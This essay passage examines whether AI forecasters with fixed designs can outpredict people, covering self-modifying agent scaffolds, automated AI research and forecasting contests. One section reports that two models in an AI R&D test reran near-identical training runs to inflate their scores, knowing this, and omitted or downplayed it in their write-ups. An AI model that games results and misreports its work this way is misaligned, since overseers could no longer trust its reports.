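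Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text. They used it to compress a gigabyte of fragments of greyscale photographs and a gigabyte of recorded speech, both cut into 2,048-byte pieces. The model's weights stayed frozen, and it started each piece with no memory of the others. They compared it with PNG and FLAC, standard formats for images and sound, and with LZMA2, a general-purpose compressor. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, using the better result where they ran a compressor on both the whole file and the pieces.

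| Compressor | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| PNG | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC | 60.9% | 30.3% |
| LZMA2 | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 53.4% | 23.1% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 43.4% | 16.4% |
| Small Transformer trained only on Wikipedia | 215.8% | 228.2% |

Chinchilla predicted both kinds of data much better than the formats engineers had designed for them. The small Transformer more than doubled the size of the files, because it gave high probabilities to wrong predictions when the data didn't look like Wikipedia. So the Transformer design doesn't guarantee general skill at prediction. The larger models' skill must have come from their size, their more varied training data or both.

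These figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than it could save by compressing one gigabyte of photographs. The model's size matters less if the aim is good predictions, since we judge predictions by their accuracy, regardless of how much storage the predictor needs.

The result for speech doesn't extend to sound in general. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) tried the same approach on more kinds of recording and found that FLAC compressed nearly all of them better. FLAC shrank one set of bird recordings about sixfold, while the language model shrank it about fourfold. The model did slightly better than FLAC on one set of music and clearly better on one set of low-quality speech recordings, which it compressed 1.8 times as much as FLAC did. Increasing the model's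 size from 7 to 13 billion parameters barely helped and often made the compression worse. Text models can therefore learn the patterns in some unfamiliar data from a short sample, but a simple program made for the job often still compresses the data better.

### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this kind of learning isn't enough for most work. Employees become useful over months as they notice and correct small mistakes, while a language model starts every session as it was when its training ended. Patel compared giving a model better instructions to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once and then handing the next student written notes on what went wrong, a method by which nobody would learn to play.

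David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argued in 2025 that systems trained on human data will struggle to go beyond human knowledge, and that future systems should learn mainly from their own experience. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) quotes them as expecting such systems to design and run their own experiments in fields such as medicine and materials science.

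Both arguments are about frozen weights rather than fixed architectures. Even if Patel, Silver and Sutton are completely right, engineers could keep retraining Karnofsky's predictor on the outcomes of its past forecasts without changing its design. But retraining can also make a network worse at tasks it had already learned.

A frozen model can also keep notes and read them later. Epoch AI tests how well this works by having models play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game in which a player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives. One game takes an experienced player two to four hours. A model plays many times, and when its context fills up, it keeps only a summary and its notes.

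The first results supported Patel. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found no improvement over 30 games for the leading models, which stayed far below the 20 objectives an expert achieves. The models mostly failed to avoid "fatigue", which removes cards from a player's deck and shortens the game. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round this way, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. They also kept using similar decks. Reading an experienced player's strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so the models had trouble using good notes as well as writing them.

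Then scores rose quickly. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen report that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, which the best human player in Epoch AI's tests had also used. Epoch AI banned the card because it let players avoid most of the planning that the game is meant to test. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the best models now score above the median human player on average and sometimes match the best human player.

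A model can score well because it was good at the game from the start, so Epoch AI also measures learning separately. It compares a model's best score in the last two of ten games with its best score when it plays only two games. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models completed 2 to 3 more. These models learned from experience while their weights were frozen.

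The test may still underestimate the models. Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to check the benchmark, found that the models let contradictions and irrelevant stories pile up in their notes, and suggested making them reorganise the notes regularly. Epoch AI refused because it wants to measure whether models do this without help. But playing 18 games instead of 10 made little difference. We would expect an employee to keep improving after ten attempts at a job, so Patel's objection still partly applies to skills that take months to learn.

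More elaborate ways of managing memory don't yet have a clear advantage over keeping past work in the input (in-context learning). Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests AI systems on 301 tasks in six sequences, in which earlier tasks can help with later ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain in-context learning has the highest average reward of the 12 systems tested, at 0.196. The same model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, averages 0.185 and costs about a quarter more. The difference is small, and the models are not the latest.

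### Updating the weights during the task

Some systems combine the two approaches and change their weights while they work. In January 2026 a method called TTT-Discover trained a model on a single problem as the model tried to solve it, so that each successful attempt made similar attempts more likely. One problem was to speed up a short program that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, runs on graphics processors. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that the result beat the best human version by more than 15%. The engineers who set the problem found that the model had used a strategy similar to the one in the best human entries but had executed it better.

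This is learning beyond what the frozen model could do, but it depended on a quick, automatic test of every attempt. The learning rule also stayed the same, so this isn't self-modification in the sense used here. The same applies to most of what researchers call self-improvement. Weston and Foerster note that leading models now routinely train on data and grades produced by models. They say that systems that improve their own architecture or rewrite their own code are still at an early stage.

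### Rewriting the scaffold

The best-known experiment with such a system is the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple programming agent built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent could run commands and edit files, and it had a scaffold of ordinary code that it was allowed to change. The system then repeated four steps 80 times:

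1. It picks an agent from an archive of all the working versions so far, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. That agent reads the records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

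The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The language model's weights stayed frozen. The agents learned to view selected lines of a file instead of all of it, to replace exact pieces of text, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. A human programmer might have made the same improvements, and the starting agent was deliberately basic. The final version did about as well as the best open human-designed agent for SWE-bench, but not as well as the best private ones.

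Two comparisons suggest that self-modification itself contributed. When the original agent wrote all the changes, its own programming never improved, and progress soon slowed. Progress also suffered when the system kept only its latest version, because one bad change could hold back all later versions. Two of the changes that led to the best agent had lowered the score at first.

The gains also carried over to other models and tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older model, the starting agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the final one solved 59.5%. An agent that had developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never practised on, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. This partly answers Karnofsky's worry that changes that pass a test may not help elsewhere. But both benchmarks consist of programming tasks, and an agent that had developed on Polyglot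 scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the starting agent.

Later systems score higher, but their results are hard to compare. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a rise from 17% to 53% for an agent called SICA, and scores of 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3% for the Mendel Gödel Machine. The last two used the same set of 60 tasks, so they solved 34 and 47. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its descendants do. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) added changes based on comparing one agent's attempts at several tasks, and on comparing agents from different lines of descent. Their system also used a newer language model, which may account for much of the difference between the two scores.

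These scores may also be somewhat too high because each system creates many agents and the reported score comes from one of the best. If 80 agents each had a true success rate of 50%, the luckiest would probably solve about 65% of 60 tasks. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by testing their top agents on 200 tasks, and it does not affect the results on other benchmarks.

The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change how it chose agents from the archive or how it tested them. *Hyperagents* (2026) removes part of this limit. It puts the code that solves tasks and the code that proposes changes in one program, which can edit both. This also lets the method work outside programming. In the original system, an agent that got better at programming also got better at changing its own code. Getting better at forecasting elections wouldn't have that effect, so a forecasting system needs to improve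 its method of self-modification separately.

All of these systems improve how they use a language model that people trained in the ordinary way. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench takes about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues left rewriting the training code for future work because training a model takes so much computation. They expect the underlying model's abilities to limit how far the scaffold can improve.

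### Inventing a training method

To get past that limit, an AI system would have to find better ways to train models. AI already helps companies improve their training, but people direct most of that work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a useful method by themselves. They chose a recent human invention called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They then asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper on that method, to improve on an older one. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

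On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and at equal training times the share fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from techniques Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, although their written reasoning shows they knew this would inflate their results. Sol didn't mention the repeats in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. A person checking the work would have noticed. A system that installed its own changes based on such results could accumulate useless ones, so it would need a test that it couldn't influence.

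Newer models had probably seen the paper in training but still didn't match its results, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the human method without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several experiments failed. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. It says that agents now make progress on research tasks whose results are easy to verify, but that tests using such tasks cover only narrow work.

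But Epoch AI's test sets a high standard. It compares the models with a human method that worked well enough to publish, and leaves out the human projects that failed. Many capable researchers would also fail to match that method with one attempt and 3,000 hours of computing. The test shows that these models couldn't reliably make a discovery of this size, but not how they compare with a typical research team. To find that out, Epoch AI would have to give several human teams the same task and budget.

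## Whether machine forecasters have passed the best people

Karnofsky's claim requires a machine with a fixed design to predict better than people do, but it doesn't require machines to invent better training methods. Researchers can test machines against people directly, and they began with the task that language models train on.

### Guessing the next word

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people guessed the next token in passages from the web, seeing the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses they were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same texts. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with 125 million parameters, beat every participant. That model needs about 2.5 × 10⁸ FLOP per token, which a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform in a quarter of a microsecond.

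Practice didn't help much. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. They struggled partly because tokens are often odd fragments of words. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably.

Accuracy ignores how confident a guess is, so the team also tried to estimate people's perplexity. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, but people can compare two. Suppose the true next word is "tea", and a player thinks "coffee" is half as likely, "water" a quarter as likely and everything else negligible. The player's probability for "tea" must then be

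1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 57%.

The researchers collected 1,640 such comparisons from 54 people, using a small language model to choose which alternatives to ask about. People had higher perplexity than GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. This result is less certain than the one for accuracy. Participants could choose only from 11 fixed probabilities, and some found the scoring hard to understand, so poor calibration may explain part of their high perplexity.

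An earlier comparison favoured people, putting human perplexity at about 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5. But Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to a study that asked people how human various sentences looked and then extrapolated far beyond the weak models of the time.

Beating people at next-token prediction is weak evidence of general ability. GPT-2 predicted text better than people but wrote it much worse, because a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor needs the right probability for all of them. Memory also helps in guessing a rare surname or the end of a legal notice. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) makes the same point about stored knowledge and adds that a model could predict tokens better than people and still plan badly. Predicting the next word of a web page, which has already been written, also differs from forecasting an election whose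 outcome nobody knows yet.

### Research results and new businesses

Skill at predicting text can still be useful for predicting other things. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues published BrainBench, which tests whether a forecaster can tell how neuroscience experiments turned out. Each question pairs the summary of a real paper with a copy that has a different result, such as activity in a brain region falling instead of rising. A model's answer was the version with the lower perplexity. The models averaged 81.4%, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about a question's topic reached 66.2%.

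The experiments were already over, so BrainBench measures how well a forecaster can judge how findings usually turn out. An altered summary may also read slightly less naturally than a real one. But the gap between models and people is large, and it fits a study by Wen and colleagues, in which experts did no better than chance at picking the more successful of two AI research ideas.

A 2026 study by Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan and colleagues avoided the problem of hindsight by using 30 technology ventures that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training data ended. Language models compared the ventures two at a time, and the researchers turned the answers into rankings. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.74 with the money eventually raised, which means it put nearly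 four out of five pairs in the right order. Rankings from 346 experienced managers and three trained investors had correlations between 0.04 and 0.45.

With only 30 ventures, though, the 95% interval around 0.74 runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.9, and the best score among several models is usually partly luck. Raising money on Kickstarter is also only the start of running a business. The managers weren't professional forecasters, so the study doesn't show how the models compare with the best people.

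### ForecastBench

The largest comparison with the best people is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, designed it to ask only about events that haven't happened yet, so that no model can have seen the answers in training. Every two weeks it releases a new set of yes-or-no questions, half of each type:

- **Dataset questions.** A program fills in a template from regularly updated records of conflicts, economies, share prices and Wikipedia pages. One asked whether riots in the Philippines would exceed their average for the past year.
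- **Market questions.** These come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. One asked whether a person would set foot on Mars by 2030.

The human benchmark comes from superforecasters, people whose records in forecasting tournaments are among the best. In July 2024, 39 of them answered questions from a set of 200. They clearly beat every model of the time, while the median member of the public did about as well as the best models.

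Newer models have answered different questions, so the Institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on the 57 market questions that have since resolved, and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. A system that scored 0.05 on easy questions where the market scored 0.04 would get +0.01 and rank below them, despite its better (lower) raw score. Dataset questions have no market price, so the Institute estimates their difficulty from how well other forecasters did.

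*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, had an overall adjusted score of 0.101, against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

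Machine forecasters seem to have caught up with the best people slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

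The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These values are too high to show a difference, but they don't prove equality, because a modest lead for either side would also fit the data.

On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in the preliminary results, which can appear about ten days after a system enters. Such early leads can disappear. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, noted in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that four Google DeepMind models were ahead on this list in March 2026 and only one was still ahead in April.

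### Objections to the human baseline

*Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's reply to the July announcement, objects mainly that ForecastBench compares models that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone, answered many questions in little time, and had little chance to revise their answers. About eight people answered each question, whereas Good Judgment normally assigns at least 16 and has them discuss it. In research on superforecasting, teams have predicted better than individuals.

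The age of the human forecasts is probably a smaller problem than the conditions people worked under. People's judgement is unlikely to have changed much in two years, although a superforecaster with today's AI tools might well do better. ForecastBench shows that machines have matched skilled people who were working in a hurry, but a well-run team of people could still be ahead.

Comparing scores on different questions could also favour one side, because the market is easier to beat when its forecast is uncertain. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, corrected for the superforecasters' mix of easy and hard questions, which moved their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The small sample of 57 resolved questions creates more uncertainty. The 95% interval is −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters and −0.0403 to −0.0055 for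 Cassi, whose adjusted score is −0.0220, so the two intervals mostly overlap.

Good Judgment also objects to the kind of questions used. Some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, can be answered largely from data. Clients more often ask about new political situations with few precedents. The objection is fair, and it limits what ForecastBench shows. But a machine that beats people by using more data still predicts better than they do, and more data was part of Karnofsky's argument from the start.

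The Institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Until its results are out, the ForecastBench comparison depends on the forecasts from 2024.

### Copying the market

A more serious objection is that some systems may be copying market prices instead of forecasting. ForecastBench's main contest gives each forecaster the market price from ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers correlated with these prices at 0.994 and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

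Dominus calculated how much forecasters gain by copying. The table shows scores for market questions in August 2026 on ForecastBench's published index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score) after the adjustment for difficulty. Higher scores are better.

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own plain models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
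| Copies the price it was shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Ordinary models did barely better than a coin toss on these questions when they weren't given the market price, and when they were given it, they did worse than if they had copied it. On the leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries scored no better than they would have by copying the price. A stricter test compared forecasts with the price on the day the forecasts were due. In that test, 442 of 527 sets of forecasts were clearly worse than the market, and none was clearly better once Dominus allowed for making 527 comparisons.

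Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market price. Other people had singled out both before the analysis, so it is reasonable to look at their results alone, and on that basis each probably added information that the price lacked. The superforecasters saw the same prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. So copying the price explains the scores of many ordinary entries, but it doesn't explain why the best machine did as well as the superforecasters.

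Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. By its account, an AI system relied heavily on market prices and only matched the market, while superforecasters beat both. Before the September 2025 interest rate cut, the superforecasters put its probability at 100%, the market in the low 90s and the AI briefly below 90%. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because someone who forecasts 100% will outscore more cautious forecasters until an expected event fails to happen.

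Some developers have made money by betting against the market. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the company FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with prices on Kalshi, a prediction market. One of the developers behind Preseen, another forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. But 6% over a few months could easily be luck, and the second result was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of how a typical AI would do.

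### Contests against live professionals

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a contest that avoids most of Good Judgment's complaints about the baseline. It picks ten professional forecasters for their records on the site, and they answer the same new questions as bots, AI systems that forecast without human help. In spring 2026 the professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see what the professionals had said.

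Metaculus first ranks the bots on questions that the professionals don't answer. The top ten become the bot team, so their luck on those questions doesn't carry over to the match. On yes-or-no questions, the team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. For an event that happens, the score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability).

This score is 100 times the difference in log loss, so 0 means the bots and the professionals did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column below shows the probability the bots gave to what happened as a share of the probability the professionals gave, calculated by undoing the logarithm.

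| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for people? | Bots' probability as a share of people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 99.7% |

For the first year the bots showed no sign of catching up, and then most of the gap closed within about a year. In spring the 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots' true share could have been anywhere from about 95% to 102%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller gap, but the improvement since spring is far too small to distinguish from chance.

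An average gap near zero can hide differences between questions. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, it was often by a larger margin. The bots were behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and ahead on numerical ones, such as the price of petrol, though each group had few questions.

Individual people still did better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. Wilson reports that by summer only four did, and four bots were among the top ten. Combining forecasts helped the bots up to a point. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 because the weak bots outnumbered the good ones.

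The Metaculus Cup is more open, with hundreds of people and some AI systems competing as individuals. People took the top two places in spring 2026, and Preseen's AI came third. In the summer cup, which ended in September, AI systems came first, second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang of Texas built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four companies that had raised a combined total of more than $15 million.

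The cup is weaker evidence than the team contest. It has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot, and its human entrants may not be the world's best. It also rewards forecasters for staying close to the truth longest, which suits a program that can check the news day and night. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls such outcomes "exhibition results" but accepts that machines are now close to people in forecasting skill. A year earlier, the same writer thought machines couldn't compete.

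Machine forecasts are already much cheaper and faster than those of the best people. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can take up to a week and cost more than $10,000, while FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. An organisation that could once afford one forecast a month can now get one for every decision it makes, even if each forecast is no better.

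### Questions the contests leave out

Most questions in these contests are about whether something will happen within a few months, but decision-makers often want to know what would happen if they took a particular action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026 on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, described several kinds of question on which nobody has shown that machines match the best people.

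One kind of question is conditional, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters and expected a new test within months. The original ForecastBench could have provided some evidence, because it asked models for the probability that two events would both happen. Dividing that by the probability of one event gives the probability of the other if that event happens. But Karger and colleagues left these questions out of the human survey because superforecasters' time is expensive.

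Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what causes what. If a bad economy helps the Democrats win and then continues, the economy will tend to be worse after a Democratic victory even if the victory did no harm. To test causal forecasts, the Institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure its effect. They can then check the forecast against that effect, which they can't do with history, though a game is much simpler than an economy.

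Both people and machines have forecast AI progress poorly. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. In November, Claude and Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. A single miss is weak evidence, but Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Basing forecasts on how often something happened in the past works well in most fields, but badly in one that keeps speeding up.

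Long-range forecasts are the hardest to check. Each dataset question in ForecastBench has eight forecast dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The superforecasters gave their answers in July 2024. The dates up to a year ahead have passed, but the next is in July 2027 and the last is in 2034, so the current results can't show whether people or machines are better at predicting the 2030s. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but nobody has rigorous evidence either way.

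Someone also has to decide what to ask. Good Judgment found in trials that AI systems wrote ambiguous questions and assumed that data existed when it didn't. People who choose the questions are much like Meehl's experts, who were better at choosing the facts than at combining them.

### How fixed the forecasters are

The leading machine forecasters are mostly language models inside scaffolds that people wrote. GreeneiBot2, the winner of Metaculus's spring bot tournament, runs several searches in parallel, reads the web pages that will settle each question, and combines forecasts from more than one run. Its developer's description includes no step in which the program rewrites itself.

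However, people keep changing these systems. Metaculus let developers update their bots during the season, for example by switching to a newer model, so a bot's result may not reflect a single fixed system. The 65 bots that Metaculus ran itself are a better test, because it left them unchanged all season. They all used the same prompt of about 30 lines, and most searched the news, forecast five times and combined the answers. The best of them, built on GPT-5.1, came 18th out of 173.

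One simple bot of this kind came first in early 2025 and another came second a few months later, but by that autumn the best of them ranked 14th, because other developers had learned to build better scaffolds. This supports Tallinn's view that competition pushes owners to keep improving their systems, although here people made the improvements. Each advantage may be brief. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasters.

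More computation also improved forecasts even when the bots' design stayed the same. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did before it answered, and the bot that reasoned more did better in all eight. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points with more reasoning and 4.6 with less. If the extra reasoning made no difference, that result would happen less than 1% of the time, though the pairs answered the same questions and so aren't fully independent.

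Systems with fixed designs can now match the best people on short-range questions. Karnofsky expected them to do far better than people, but they haven't yet done so in any contest. They also rely on human work. They read journalists' reports and often market prices, and a system that needs those prices to forecast well hasn't replaced the people who set them. Preseen is also trying to score pundits' records to decide whose views to include.

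Forecasting companies can improve a bot in a way that doesn't work for people. They can show it only the information available before some past event, see what it predicts, change its instructions and ask again as if for the first time. A person can't forget how an election turned out. Developers now make these changes, but a program could choose them and install them in its own scaffold, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does for programming. Testing a bot on thousands of past questions takes less computation than the simulated world that Karnofsky thought necessary. The test is valid only if the model didn't learn the answers in training, and most of the questions cover events that took weeks or months to resolve.

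## How much better than people any predictor could be

On short-range questions, the best machine forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people. Machines may become much better, or people may already be close to the best that any forecaster can do. The results so far fit both possibilities. How much better a forecaster could be depends on how much of people's error is avoidable.

### The lowest possible error

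Suppose an event has a chance *p* of happening, given the information available, and a forecaster says *q*. The forecaster's expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero if the forecast is exactly right and positive otherwise, so no forecast has an expected score below *p*(1 − *p*). In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) call *p*(1 − *p*) irreducible error and the last term learning error.

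| True chance | Best possible score | Score if ten points off | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.26 | 4% |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.0575 | 21% |

A forecast that is off by ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected error in both rows, but on the even question that is small next to the error even a perfect forecaster would have. A contest full of near-even questions will therefore give good and bad forecasters similar scores.

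The lowest possible score also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose someone finds a way to sort a set of events, each given a 50% chance, into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance and one with a 10% chance. The lowest possible score then falls from 0.25 to 0.09. People can therefore make the best possible use of what they know and still score much worse than a better-informed predictor could.

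### Evidence that people are near the limit

Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, compared betting markets with very simple formulas on more than 7,000 American football games. Their formula starts from the home team's usual 58% chance of winning and adds half the difference between the two teams' recent win rates. If the home team has won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors have won 8, the formula gives

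0.58 + (0.75 − 0.50) / 2 = 70.5%.

The formula ignores factors such as injuries and tactics, yet its typical error in predicting the final margin was 13.7 points, only 3% more than the market's 13.3. For the opening weekends of 97 films, the market was 6% more accurate than a formula that used the number of screens and web searches. The market's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.9, compared with 2.0 for the formula and 6.7 for guessing the same average for every film.

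Football leagues try to keep teams evenly matched, which could hide the market's skill. But even in games between a winning team and a losing one, the two markets studied had errors of 13.0 and 13.2 points, compared with 13.5 for the formula. These results show that extra sophistication gained little. Better predictions may still have been possible, because the market and the formula could both have missed the same things, though many gamblers had a financial incentive to find them.

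The Fragile Families Challenge, reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), found something similar for people's lives. Researchers received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, nearly all recorded between a child's birth and age nine. In all, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, such as school grades and eviction. For grades and material hardship, the best entries had about 20% less squared error than guessing the average. For the other four outcomes, they had about 5% less. A formula with four variables did only slightly worse. The teams' predictions were also much closer to each other than to the actual outcomes.

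Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families. One girl's father had died after the period the data covered, and her grades fell. During the one term whose grades were being predicted, one boy had attended online school from the basement, where he often played video games. The best model had predicted a grade average of 3.15, and he got 1.75. Neither event appeared in the earlier data. Another girl had described herself as "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four answers, but the survey had no way to record that the two physically fought. A better survey question would have reduced the irreducible error in her case.

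Some of the error was probably learning error, though. The teams had grades for only 2,121 children, and even a model limited to 1,000 of the variables and their pairs has 500,500 numbers to estimate. Different kinds of data may also help. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that models given essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted the writers' cognition and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment. The Challenge is strong evidence that surveys of this size predict individual lives poorly, but weaker evidence that nothing could predict them well.

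Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the argument to world affairs in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think machines far outperform people only in the few tasks, such as chess, where human limitations like slowness matter a great deal. They expect most of the remaining error in geopolitical forecasting to be irreducible, so they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software.

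Narayanan and Kapoor also say it is unclear how much to allow for minor human flaws such as poor calibration. This makes their prediction hard to test, because a machine could win mainly by avoiding those flaws. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people working without AI by the end of November 2026. Neither people nor machines had a clear lead in the main contests up to summer 2026, so the results don't prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong.

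### Reasons to expect room for improvement

Kaj Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but doubts that people are close to them. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), he notes that things like the width of the birth canal and the brain's energy supply limit human intelligence. It would be a coincidence if these constraints stopped us just where more intelligence stops being useful.

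Sotala expects machines to improve on people partly through larger simulations. When experts imagine how a situation will develop, they usually handle about three causes and six steps. In 2014, a superforecaster considering whether Saudi Arabia would support cuts in oil production listed its cash reserves, its social spending and American drilling, then concluded "Feels no-ish, 80%". The answer was right, but the forecaster had no explicit model of how these factors affected each other. A machine could build such a model with many more factors and correct it when it failed. For example, an economist's forecast of Polish unemployment after communism was too high, probably because the government closed fewer factories than it had promised. The next version of the model could include the government's reluctance to close factories.

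A predictor's other advantage over people is recognising patterns. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had good theories and measurements, so a field that looks unpredictable may only lack the right tools. Programs can already use a person's Facebook "likes" to judge their personality slightly more accurately than their friends can.

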